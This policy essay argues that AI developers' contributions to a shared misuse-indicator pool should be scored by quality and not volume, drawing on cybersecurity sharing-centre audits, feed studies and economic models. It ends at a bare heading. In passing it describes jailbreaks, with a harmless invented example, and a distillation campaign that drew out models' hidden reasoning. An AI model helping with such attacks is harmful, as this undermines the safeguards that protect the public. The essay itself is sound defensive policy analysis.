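# Judging AI developers' contributions to a shared pool of misuse indicators by quality and not by volume: what cybersecurity sharing centres can teach

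## What sharing centres and AI developers exchange

In threat-information sharing, organisations that face the same attackers tell one another what they have seen. Cybersecurity has had formal bodies for this since the late 1990s. Since March 2025, a group of frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) has done something similar for the abuse of AI. The unit of exchange is the indicator, a shareable piece of evidence of hostile activity, such as an internet address, a file fingerprint or a pattern of behaviour. Members submit indicators to a shared store, the pool, and take out what others have put in.

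To judge which of two AI labs contributed more to a shared pool, one has to know what their items are, what the items do for the recipients, and what each lab could have given. Suppose one lab submits 10,000 items in a year and the other submits twelve. The 10,000 could be a single jailbreak (an input or method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to block) that a script reworded 10,000 times, while the twelve could be methods nobody else had noticed, each with a fix attached. Or the 10,000 could be live accounts in the hands of a criminal group, while the twelve could be jailbreaks that anyone could copy from a public website.

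### The sharing centre

In cybersecurity, organisations in the same sector usually exchange information on security threats through a member body called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. The model comes from Bill Clinton's *Presidential Decision Directive 63* (1998), an order on protecting the infrastructure that the United States depends on, such as banking, electric power, water and communications. Clinton told federal officials to "strongly encourage" the owners and operators of that infrastructure to create a centre, and left its design to them. He suggested that it could be patterned on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and he wanted it to have no regulatory or law-enforcement mission. He said its success would depend on "timeliness, accessibility, coordination, flexibility, utility and acceptability", a list that does not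 include the amount of information.

Sectors then built their own centres. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) recorded that an existing coordination body for telephone companies became the telecommunications ISAC in early 2000.

Under Clinton's directive, such a centre's job is to gather, analyse, sanitise and disseminate information. For example, a member's security team might notice an internet address that keeps sending fake invoices to its staff. The team submits the address through a web portal or an automatic feed, along with whatever it knows about the sender. Analysts at the centre compare the report with others, sanitise it by removing details that would identify the victim, and send the result to the members. The other members load the address into their own filters. Sanitising can make it harder to score members, because if the centre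 removes the submitter's name, recipients can judge whether the item helped them but only the centre knows whom to credit.

Submitters also want a say in how far their information travels. The common tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a message or document:

- TLP:RED keeps it to the individual people who receive it.
- TLP:AMBER lets them pass it on, to those who need it, within their own organisation and to its clients. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
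- TLP:GREEN opens it to the wider security community but not to the public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

A recent example of the last is a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which warns about Chinese companies that extract the capabilities of American AI models. Anyone may forward it. The protocol relies on trust, since a coloured label does not physically stop anyone from forwarding an email. It also makes members harder to compare, because an excellent indicator shared under TLP:RED may help far fewer people than a mediocre one shared under TLP:GREEN.

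### Members who sell what they share

A bank gives up very little by sharing a list of malicious internet addresses with its ISAC, because banks compete over loans and deposits rather than over such lists. It also gains if the whole sector becomes harder to rob. Hospitals are in much the same position.

The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) is a non-profit through which competing security companies share threat data, even though they use such data to build the protection they sell. A company that shares a new indicator lets its rivals block an attack that only its own customers were protected from before. The ISAO Standards Organization, a US body that supports sharing groups, argues that joining is still worthwhile because each member holds different information and gets quick access to data it would otherwise lack. CTA members must also connect to its platform and meet a minimum sharing requirement,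 measured in points.

AI labs look more like the CTA's members than like banks. There are few of them, they compete for the same customers, and the information they would share is about their own products. A lab that reports a jailbreak in its own model tells its rivals where that model is weak. A lab that shares a good defence gives away something customers might have paid for. No AI lab depends on selling misuse indicators for its income, though, so the commercial loss from sharing one is probably smaller than for a security company.

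Distillation is one subject on which the labs' commercial interests favour sharing. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case without the owner's permission. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had begun exchanging information to detect it. A lab would struggle to do this alone because, according to the three US agencies, the Chinese companies they accuse spread their requests over multiple providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. Each lab therefore sees only part of the activity, and an item that looks trivial to the lab that found it may be what another lab was missing. This is a reason to pool information and to be wary of letting the submitter judge an item's worth.

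### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Those three labs exchange their information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Its founding mandate included secure channels for sharing information about AI safety and risks. The sharing began informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to be notified.

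The formal arrangement dates from 28 March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed. The agreement is voluntary, for members only, and limited to risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. It covers three categories of information.

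*Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about suspected actors and routes of attack, as well as ordinary cyber-threat indicators. *Capabilities of concern* are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

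A capability of concern is something a model is worryingly good at, whether or not anyone has misused it. A lab may find one while testing a new model and warn other labs before any misuse occurs. This warning is not a misuse indicator, which is evidence that someone is abusing or attacking a model. A scheme that scored only misuse indicators would therefore give the lab no credit for the warning, even though it might be the most important one that year.

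The agreement also limits what recipients may do with what they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, all of which serve safety or security. For example, a lab may use a shared jailbreak to train its model to refuse, to test its safeguards or to improve its monitoring, and it may use shared information in safety research. These limits go beyond the Traffic Light Protocol, which governs who may see an item, and they make sense when the recipient is a competitor.

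In the same brief, the forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its workshop slides of the same title (2026). It wants the two kept separate because companies will withhold information if sharing it can trigger a legal duty or a penalty. A contribution score that regulators could read as a compliance record would presumably have the same effect. Antitrust law also makes rivals cautious about sharing, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to reduce that caution.

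### Who is in, and what they have shared

The forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that these are the members and that all six are party to the agreement (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, gives the full testimony). The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for admission. A firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, disclose publicly how it evaluates their risks, have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, support safety research, and commit to taking part in the forum's work and helping to fund it for at least three years. Unlike the CTA's conditions, these don't include a minimum amount of shared information.

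All other developers are outside the pool, so it covers only part of the industry. One of them is the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models. The three US agencies name Grok, along with Claude, GPT and Gemini, as a target of distillation, so the company probably holds evidence the members would like to see. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also outside. They are two of the Chinese developers that the agencies accuse of doing the distilling, and the US government regards them as part of the threat.

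In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum announced a plan to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on the expansion and was also exploring exchanges with governments. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before building new ones, while the US government has planned its own ISAC for AI.

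The February update briefly lists what members have exchanged: security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum then used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could come from an attacker or from a legitimate biologist or security engineer. The forum said the exchange supported its members' efforts to make their models safer, and in May it went further, reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It described none of these improvements, which is understandable given how sensitive the material is, but outsiders therefore have to rely on the forum's own account.

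No public figures exist on who contributed what. The update gives no count of items, in total or by firm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list contains no report on members' contributions, and its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only the announcement, the update and the brief. All six firms may give generously, or two of them may supply nearly everything.

### Kinds of misuse indicator

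The items themselves vary a good deal. The table gives one invented and harmless illustration of each main kind.

| Kind | What a lab shares | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A prompt or method that gets past a model's safeguards | A user asks for a scene from a play, and a character recites the secret biscuit recipe that the model had refused to reveal |
| Account trace | Details that link accounts to one another or to an actor | Forty accounts, opened in one afternoon, all pay with the same card |
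| Network trace | An address or service through which the abuse arrives | The forty accounts all log in through one small reselling service |
| Usage pattern | Behaviour that gives the user away | An account asks 3,000 arithmetic puzzles overnight, evenly spaced, and wants the full reasoning each time |
| Prompt fingerprint | A short code that a program computes from a prompt's text | "Write a poem about rain" becomes a string of 64 characters |

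Jailbreaks, which Anthropic describes as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", are the kind of indicator that most clearly has no counterpart in older cybersecurity pools. But a bank's security team would recognise network traces at once. The three agencies give real examples of both account and network traces, including premium subscriptions that teams of developers buy in bulk and share, and grey-market proxies called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from.

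OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an example of a usage pattern. Without breaking into anything, the operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models to bring out the protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which users do not normally see. To recognise such a campaign, a lab needs a description of the behaviour, which a list of addresses does not provide.

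A fingerprint lets two labs check whether they have seen the same prompt without sharing its text, which is useful when the text is dangerous or private. With the simplest kind of fingerprint, changing one comma in the prompt produces an entirely different fingerprint. A lab that wanted to look generous could therefore turn one jailbreak into 10,000 technically accurate fingerprints in a few seconds.

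### Volume, quality and free-riding

Volume is the number of indicators a member submits. It is easy to measure and seems objective, but it depends on what someone decides to count as one indicator. A pool could record a jailbreak with 500 rewordings as one indicator or as 500.

A contribution's quality is how much it helps other members protect themselves. An indicator helps more if it is correct (the suspicious address belongs to an attacker, not to a school whose pupils share a connection), if it is relevant to systems the recipients run, and if they did not already have it. It also helps more if it comes with context, meaning who is behind the activity, what they want, how sure the submitter is and what to do about it. And it has to arrive in time. These requirements can conflict. A lab that spends three weeks confirming a report makes it more reliable, but the delay makes it less useful.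 Quality also depends on the recipient, since a report of a jailbreak is very useful to a lab whose model is vulnerable to it and almost useless to one that has already fixed the flaw.

The forum already favours quality in principle. In its May brief, it warned against burdening participants with "low-value noise", meaning information without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. Meserole's advice to Congress included the heading "Focus on Signal Rather than Volume". *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the forum has also proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. This would not yet grade the lab that reported the jailbreak, for example on how long it took to find it or how long it waited to report it.

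Free-riding is drawing on the pool while contributing little that is useful, despite being able to contribute more. It is tempting because one member's reading does not use up the information, so a lab gets the same protection from the pool this week whether or not it contributes. It is hard to tell how much a member is able to contribute. A lab with few users may submit twelve items because it saw only twelve, while a company that also hosts other developers' models on its cloud may see traces that those developers cannot, and so have more to give. The pool records what members submitted but not what they kept back, so a low count alone does not prove free-riding. A lab with a high count may also be free-riding if, for example, it submits 10,000 rewordings of a single jailbreak while reading everything the others send.

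## What happened when indicator sharing was counted by volume

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free service through which the US government, companies and foreign partners exchange threat indicators from machine to machine. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in March 2016, and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs it. A participant's computer sends an indicator, software checks it for personal information, and an analyst reviews anything the software flags. AIS then passes the indicator to other participants without naming the submitter.

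The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires government auditors to count the indicators that pass through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists this count among the duties of the inspectors general of seven departments and offices. The inspectors general must also judge whether agencies share indicators in a timely and adequate way, but they have relied mainly on interviews and small samples to do so.

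The table shows the result. Most of the figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). The 2016 indicator count comes from an earlier DHS OIG audit, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). From 2017, the counts include "defensive measures", such as rules for blocking an attack.

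| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | about 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

These totals include some indicators more than once. AIS has one collection for federal agencies, one for all participants, and a small one for organisations that sign a separate agreement, and an item that goes into two collections counts twice. For 2018, CISA reported 407,831 indicators for private participants and 4 million for federal agencies. The federal figure already included the private items, but the total in the table adds the two together.

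### Many recipients, few submitters

AIS had 142% more participants in 2018 than in 2016, but hardly any of them submitted indicators. DHS OIG found that 2 of 188 participants did so in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018, while the rest only received them. CISA supplemented the feeds with commercially available data and indicators its analysts had extracted from classified sources. DHS OIG did not repeat the count of submitters among its main findings in 2022 or 2025, so those findings don't show whether the proportion improved.

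In the 2020 review, the auditors asked 17 participants about the indicators. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do about them, and six had to add information from other sources. Some also reported false positives, which are harmless things marked as threats. Five called the programme effective or helpful. The auditors had already warned in 2017 that the department emphasised "timeliness, velocity, and volume" while its system failed to provide quality or context.

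DHS OIG called the shortage of submitters the main obstacle to better quality and urged CISA to recruit more of them. More submitters improve quality only if they have something useful to add and the system lets them explain it. AIS handled explanation poorly, because it restricted some of the fields that could have held context and left others optional. It was also understaffed. In 2017 and 2018 nobody worked on it full time, and the share of the programme manager's time spent on it fell from 50% to 20%.

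The next audit covered 2019 and 2020, when CISA reported a 162% rise in indicators. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) describes how auditors tried and failed to verify that figure. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask contractors to run a query. The staff showed the auditors two diagrams of the same archive, with data flowing in different directions. Officials also admitted that they could not confirm how many distinct indicators AIS had shared.

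The auditors interviewed eight participants this time and heard that most indicators still lacked enough context to act on. Private companies complained that the public feed had flagged things already known to be safe. Such mistakes can harm the recipient more than a useless item would, because a security team that trusts the feed may block a legitimate service. CISA responded by improving a list of known-safe items that AIS should never send.

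### One partner left and another arrived

The number of shared indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, DHS OIG reported in 2024. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the auditors attributed the drop largely to "a key Federal agency" that stopped sharing. The agency, which the auditors did not name, had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS.

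The departure explains about four fifths of the fall. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal collection fell from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022. That is a loss of 9.07 million, and AIS as a whole lost 9.08 million in the same year. DHS OIG says the departing partner had shared about 9 million, so its departure accounts for nearly all of the 2022 loss. The rest of the fall, about 2.2 million, came in 2021, before the partner left.

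The number of participants halved from 304 to 150 between 2020 and 2021, while the number of indicators fell by only 18%. Most of the organisations that left had probably contributed little or nothing, which fits the submitter counts from 2017 and 2018. The auditors blamed the loss on poor outreach. CISA did pause its outreach in May 2022, but most of the participants it lost had already left by then.

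In 2024 the count went back up almost tenfold. DHS OIG traced the increase to one private partner, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on indicators from its own customers. The platform supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Each share comes to about 4.4 million items, so they are presumably the same items counted twice. Without the platform, the total would have grown by about 40%, from 1.05 million in 2023 to roughly 1.5 million, instead of by about 900%.

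The recovery looks even smaller in the recipients' own figures. IC OIG reports that the Department of Energy received 180,790 items through AIS in 2023 and 274,972 in 2024. The Department of Justice received 184,310 in 2023 and 123,172 in 2024, so its intake fell by a third in the year that the pool grew tenfold. The auditors give no reason. The departments may have filtered the feed or counted differently from CISA, but either way the headline figure measures what CISA made available and is a poor guide to how much recipients took in.

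AIS cost about $1 million a month on average, according to CISA officials. If the cost was the same in both years, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to a little over $1 in 2024. A manager who judged AIS by that ratio would have considered 2024 a great success, even though the drop came from one new connection.

By September 2025 CISA was planning to fold AIS into a broader platform called Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, with measures of the quality of shared information. It had no near-term plan to close AIS, but it promised to evaluate the costs and benefits by 30 June 2026, in case the 2015 Act expired.

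### The auditors relied on counts too

CISA's auditors arguably pushed it towards volume. In 2022 DHS OIG recommended a formal process for verifying the number of indicators. CISA answered that it had just introduced an "opinion score", which tells recipients whether other sources corroborate an item. The auditors rejected this answer and kept the recommendation open until CISA could document its totals. Two years later, news reports picked out the 93% fall in volume. An official who read these audits could reasonably conclude that a large total would satisfy the auditors regardless of the indicators' quality.

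I would not push this reply too far.

 

The recommendation was about numbers, and an agency that cannot count its distinct indicators can't tell how many are duplicates. DHS OIG also said in the same audit that the scoring method should improve quality. Its auditors had complained about missing context in 2017, 2020 and 2022, so CISA could not have thought they cared only about volume.

One weakness of the audits is that DHS OIG heard from few recipients. It heard from 17 participants for the 2020 review, eight for the 2022 review, and ten of the 135 it approached for the 2025 audit. All ten were private organisations, and those interviewed found AIS useful. Recipients who like the service may well be more likely to answer, so this praise does not cancel the earlier complaints, but those complaints also rest on small samples.

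AIS was also only one of many channels. IC OIG lists emails, written reports, websites and face-to-face meetings, along with FBI alerts, Treasury circulars and an Energy programme that collects indicators from devices at the edges of company networks. A malware analysis report explains far more than an internet address alone, so much of the richer material was probably shared outside AIS. However, the auditors did not compare the channels item by item, and the other channels had problems too. The Treasury's security operations centre, which had opted out of AIS, said information from CISA reached it weeks or months after the attackers were active.

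The count of 105 direct participants in 2024 also understates how many organisations the indicators could reach. Sharing centres and commercial products pass AIS data on, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that CISA had agreements with 15 threat-intelligence companies to make the service easier for agencies to use.

### What a closer look at the indicators found

The complaints about AIS come from people who used the feed. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, a 2024 study by Jin, Kim and colleagues, directly examined the data in such feeds. The researchers started with 84 services connected with STIX, the standard machine-readable format that AIS also uses, and kept the ten that published data openly and were still accessible. AIS was not one of them. They gathered everything the ten had published between October 2014 and April 2023, which came to 10.39 million objects. Most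 were indicators, and the rest were related records, such as descriptions of hacker groups.

Only 6.36 million objects remained after the researchers removed duplicates. In a typical source, about 38% of the objects repeated something that source had already published, and in the worst source 69% did. Only about 4% overlapped with another source. Anyone scoring contributions should therefore check each member's submissions against its own past submissions as well as everyone else's. The AIS audits show double counting across collections, but the amount of repetition within a collection is unknown. It is only an inference that AIS resembled the open feeds.

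Counting by volume also gives full credit to items that arrive too late. The feeds were quick to list web addresses, 72% of which appeared no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links with many antivirus engines. They were much slower with fingerprints of malicious files. Two sources published the fingerprint of the first known sample of the WannaCry ransomware, 96 and 109 days after its first detection. By then it would have been more useful for investigating an old attack than for stopping a new one.

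Items can also stay in the pool after they go out of date. An attacker may abandon an internet address within days, and its next user may be harmless. Only 1.4% of the indicators in the newer version of STIX carried an expiry date, so recipients had to work out for themselves whether the other 98.6% were still valid. The Department of Commerce had the same difficulty with AIS, where many items lacked the information needed to tell whether they were still relevant. These audits did not measure how many items were out of date.

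Missing context is better established, since AIS recipients complained of it in successive audits and Jin and colleagues found it in the data. File fingerprints and web addresses made up over 90% of what they collected. In the newer version of STIX, 98% of indicators described the method of attack only in free text, which an analyst can read but software cannot easily use. In the older version, 3,482 of 3.85 million indicators (0.09%) came with a rule that security software could use to detect the attack. This is weaker evidence of missing context, because a filter can block a malicious web address without a separate rule.

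The researchers also found that 19% of threat-actor records wrongly named a piece of malware or a technique instead of a group. But only about 1,400 of the 6.36 million objects were such records, so this is weak evidence of how accurate the whole collection was. To test accuracy more widely, the researchers checked 672,985 indicators against scanning services. At least one VirusTotal engine flagged 97% of the web addresses, but only 51% of the internet (IP) addresses and 40% of the domain names. The unflagged items may not all be errors, because the scanners may have missed some real threats and some addresses may have changed hands. Still, a count would score 10,000 web addresses the same as 10,000 domain names, even though the two types were clearly not equally reliable.

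The study itself judges by volume at one point. It compares the average of 2,063 unique objects a day with the 450,000 or more new malware samples and unwanted programs that a testing institute records daily, and concludes that the feeds share too little. But many samples are minor variants of one another, and one good description of a malware family could help against thousands of samples. The researchers also did not track what recipients did with the data, so they could not say how much protection a large or a small feed provided.

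The counts show directly that sharing depended on a few large contributors. Two services supplied about four fifths of all the objects in the study, and one of them stopped sharing in June 2022, the same year that AIS lost its main federal partner. A pool of six AI developers could easily become just as lopsided. That would not be a fault in itself, but a rising total could then hide that five of the six had stopped contributing.

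## Telling free-riding from other reasons for sharing little

If five of the six labs in a pool stopped contributing, the pool's records would show that they had stopped but not why. The reason matters because it determines the remedy. A threat of expulsion might persuade a lab that keeps good indicators to itself to share them, but it would not help a lab whose two analysts have no time to write reports. Some of the many AIS participants that submitted no indicators may have had nothing to send.

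### A pool of six labs

Suppose that six labs share a pool. A year's contribution takes a lab 3 units of staff time and legal review, and it is worth 1 unit to each of the other five. A lab that contributes alone loses 3, although the group gains 5 - 3 = 2. If all six contribute, each lab receives 5, spends 3 and ends up 2 better off than without a pool. But any one lab could do better by stopping, because it would then receive 5 and spend nothing. All six have this incentive, so the pool may end up empty even though every lab would prefer a full pool to an empty one.

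The pool could shut out labs that don't contribute. A lab would then choose between contributing, which brings it 2, and staying out, which brings it 0. But this works only if enough other labs contribute. With three other contributors, a lab receives 3 and gives up 3, so it needs at least four others to gain anything. A pool with a strict exclusion rule could therefore fail to start because every lab was waiting for the rest.

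Rivalry makes the problem harder. Suppose that helping each rival also lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5, for example because the rival fixes a weakness and wins some of the contributor's customers. With five rivals, the total loss is 2.5. A lab in a full pool now gets 5 - 3 - 2.5 = -0.5, so it would rather be outside, and the threat of exclusion no longer works.

Because the same few labs deal with one another year after year, they can sometimes keep sharing without a formal rule. Each lab might contribute for as long as the others do and stop when they stop. This can't work at a rivalry cost of 0.5, because every lab is then worse off in a full pool than with no pool. It can work only if the cost is below 0.4 per rival, the level at which labs are equally well off with a full pool or none.

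At a rivalry cost of 0.3 per rival, for example, a contributor gains 0.5 a year. A lab that withheld would gain 5 in the first year, before the others reacted, and nothing afterwards, so a contributor would need ten years to gain as much. Without any rivalry cost, a contributor would gain 2 a year and be ahead by the third year. Close rivals therefore have to look much further ahead, which is a lot to ask in an industry that changes as fast as AI. It would help if labs noticed withholding sooner. If they noticed within a month, the lab that withheld would gain only a month's worth of free information, and ten months of contributing would make up for it.

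The other numbers can change too. If better software and standard forms cut the cost of contributing from 3 to 2, each lab would gain 0.5 even at the original rivalry cost. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use shared information presumably reduce the rivalry cost. The example also includes only the labs' gains and losses. Much of the harm from AI misuse falls on other people, so a pool could be worthwhile for society even if the labs lose by it.

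### How sharing reduces effort

In this example a lab already has a contribution and only decides whether to send it, but in practice it must first decide how hard to look for threats. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents an economic model of both decisions.

The model has two firms, each with one set of data to protect. Firm 1 spends *x*₁ on security and shares a fraction *θ*₁ of what it learns, and firm 2 does the same with *x*₂ and *θ*₂. The probability *P* that someone breaches firm 1's data falls with its own spending and with what it receives from firm 2, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimise its total expected cost:

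*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁

Here *L*₁ is firm 1's loss from a breach. Gordon and colleagues assume that this loss is fixed and that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. They deliberately left out rivalry to look for less obvious obstacles to sharing.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 without sharing. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends about $6.67 and receives about $3.33 worth of information from the other, so it is as well protected as before at two thirds of the cost.

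Now suppose firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues. Firm 2 receives nothing, so it goes back to spending 10. It still passes on half, so firm 1 receives 5 and needs to spend only 5. Firm 1 saves 1.67 by not sharing. Firm 2 has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, each spends 10 again.

This is a surprising reason to withhold, since sharing costs nothing in the model and the firms aren't rivals. Firm 1 gains because withholding makes firm 2 work harder, and firm 2 then shares some of the results of that extra work. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms free to choose how much to share will share nothing. However, the firms in the model set their sharing only once, so firm 2 can't respond by cutting firm 1 off. Withholding would be less attractive if it could, as AI labs can.

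In the model, a rule that forces members to share makes both firms better off than without sharing, but each still ignores the benefit of its spending to the other, so the two together would gain if either spent a little more. Receiving information can even leave a firm less protected. In one numerical example, a firm that starts to receive information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. If an AI lab made the same choice, the people harmed by the additional misuse would get none of the savings.

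A low contribution is hard to explain because it depends on both how hard a lab looks and how much it shares of what it finds, and the pool's other members see only the result. A lab that contributes two useful indicators may have found ten and withheld eight, or it may have found two and shared both. In the second case, the lab may have stopped looking because the other labs' reports were so good. That is a form of free-riding if the lab had the resources to look harder, but ordering it to share everything it has would not produce any more indicators.

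Gordon and colleagues had little evidence on how much firms shared. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. The result fits their model, but most companies might also have stayed quiet because they were embarrassed or short of staff.

As a remedy, they suggest that the sharing body charge each member for the losses the other members actually suffered, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those other members should expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then treat the others' losses as its own. To set the subsidy, the body would have to know every member's potential losses and how each member's spending affects the risk of a breach. AI labs would find it hard to agree on such figures for a jailbreak, especially when the victims are outsiders.

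### When a rival's gain comes back

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models competition between two firms that sell similar products. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. In the model, shared information could leak and frighten a firm's customers, some of whom may go to the rival. Sharing also gives customers more confidence in the rival's security, which raises demand for the rival's product.

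Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms share more as their products become more alike. When one firm's sharing raises demand for a rival's product, the rival can charge more, and the firm that shared can then keep its own price up without losing as many customers. This benefit is larger when the products are more alike, because a price war would hurt both firms more. If the same effect held in the six-lab example, a contributor would gain from helping its rivals. At a gain of 0.5 per rival, a lab in a full pool would get 5 - 3 + 2.5 = 4.5.

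They also found that larger firms share more, because the benefit grows with sales, and that sharing by one firm encourages the other to share. If one firm commits first, both earn higher profits than if they had decided at the same time. A large developer could go first, which might help a pool in which every lab is waiting for the others.

These results depend on strong conditions. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither firm shares anything in equilibrium. Closer competition encourages sharing only if a firm doesn't lose too many customers when its rival invests in security. In a version of the model where shared information lowers the rival's cost for each additional sale, the rival has a reason to cut its price, which weakens the incentive to share.

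AI labs may be closer to this last version. A lab that runs a safety filter on every request has security costs that grow with use, so sharing an improvement to the filter could help a rival undercut its prices. But a serious incident at one lab could make customers wary of all labs, and then each would gain from making the others safer. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of information. Labs have a common interest in catching distillation, but a lab with an unusually good defence has a commercial reason to keep it to itself. A lab that withholds information for competitive reasons is therefore likely to do so selectively, and may freely share whatever gives it no advantage.

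### What members of a Swiss centre reported

Both models assume that firms calculate their interests and act on them. For *To share or not to share* (2019), Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues instead surveyed the people who do the sharing. In late 2017 they questioned the 424 members of MELANI-net, the Swiss national ISAC, who were senior managers responsible for security at banks, energy companies, government offices and other critical organisations. Membership and sharing were both voluntary. The survey received 262 responses, of which 188 were complete enough for the main analysis.

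The study measured sharing in two ways. For *frequency*, members rated statements such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI" from 1 to 5. For *intensity*, members said how often they commented on information someone else had shared, from never to every time. In this centre, a comment was usually the first step towards a face-to-face meeting where the two people exchanged details.

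The researchers predicted that members would share more if they thought sharing was valuable, expected something in return, trusted the others' information, or hoped to improve their reputation, and less if they found sharing burdensome. They split returns into social reciprocity, meaning help from other members, and transactional reciprocity, meaning better pay or job security. The table gives the results of their fullest analysis, which also controlled for age, education, industry and length of membership.

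| What the member believed | Frequency of sharing | Intensity of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing takes a lot of time and effort | -0.23 | -0.48 |
| Other members will help me in return | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| I will get better pay or job security | +0.24 | no clear link |
| Other members' knowledge is reliable and useful | +0.30 | no clear link |
| Sharing helps protect my organisation | no clear link | +0.36 |
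| Sharing improves my reputation | no clear link | no clear link |

Each frequency figure is roughly the change in sharing frequency, in points on the five-point scale, associated with a one-point stronger belief. The intensity figures use a different statistical scale, so they can be compared only with each other. Only beliefs about cost and social reciprocity were clearly linked to both the frequency and the intensity of sharing, and cost had the strongest link to intensity.

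None of the links was large. Members typically differed from the average by about 0.65 points on the cost scale, which goes with a difference of only about 0.15 points in frequency. An earlier version of the study, *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information* by Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, states that its main factors explain about 68% of the variance. That figure comes from a check on how well the questionnaire's items group together, and it doesn't measure how well the beliefs predict sharing.

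Members who stayed quiet may still have thought sharing was useful. On average they rated its value at 4.1 out of 5, but their average commenting frequency was between "rarely" (less than 10% of their chances) and "occasionally" (about 30%). Lack of time is one plausible reason for the gap. The earlier version called the cost measure "institutional barriers", which suggests rules and legal obstacles, but all four of its statements were about time or effort. The study is therefore better evidence about time pressure than about legal obstacles.

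The survey is even weaker evidence about rivalry. The trust questions covered whether colleagues' knowledge was reliable, effective and useful. The researchers had also asked whether colleagues would take advantage of shared knowledge, but dropped that question because it didn't fit statistically with the others. It might have been the most important question for AI labs. The survey also relied on members' self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show cause and effect. For example, members who share often may find it less of a burden because practice has made them quicker.

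### Free-riding over time

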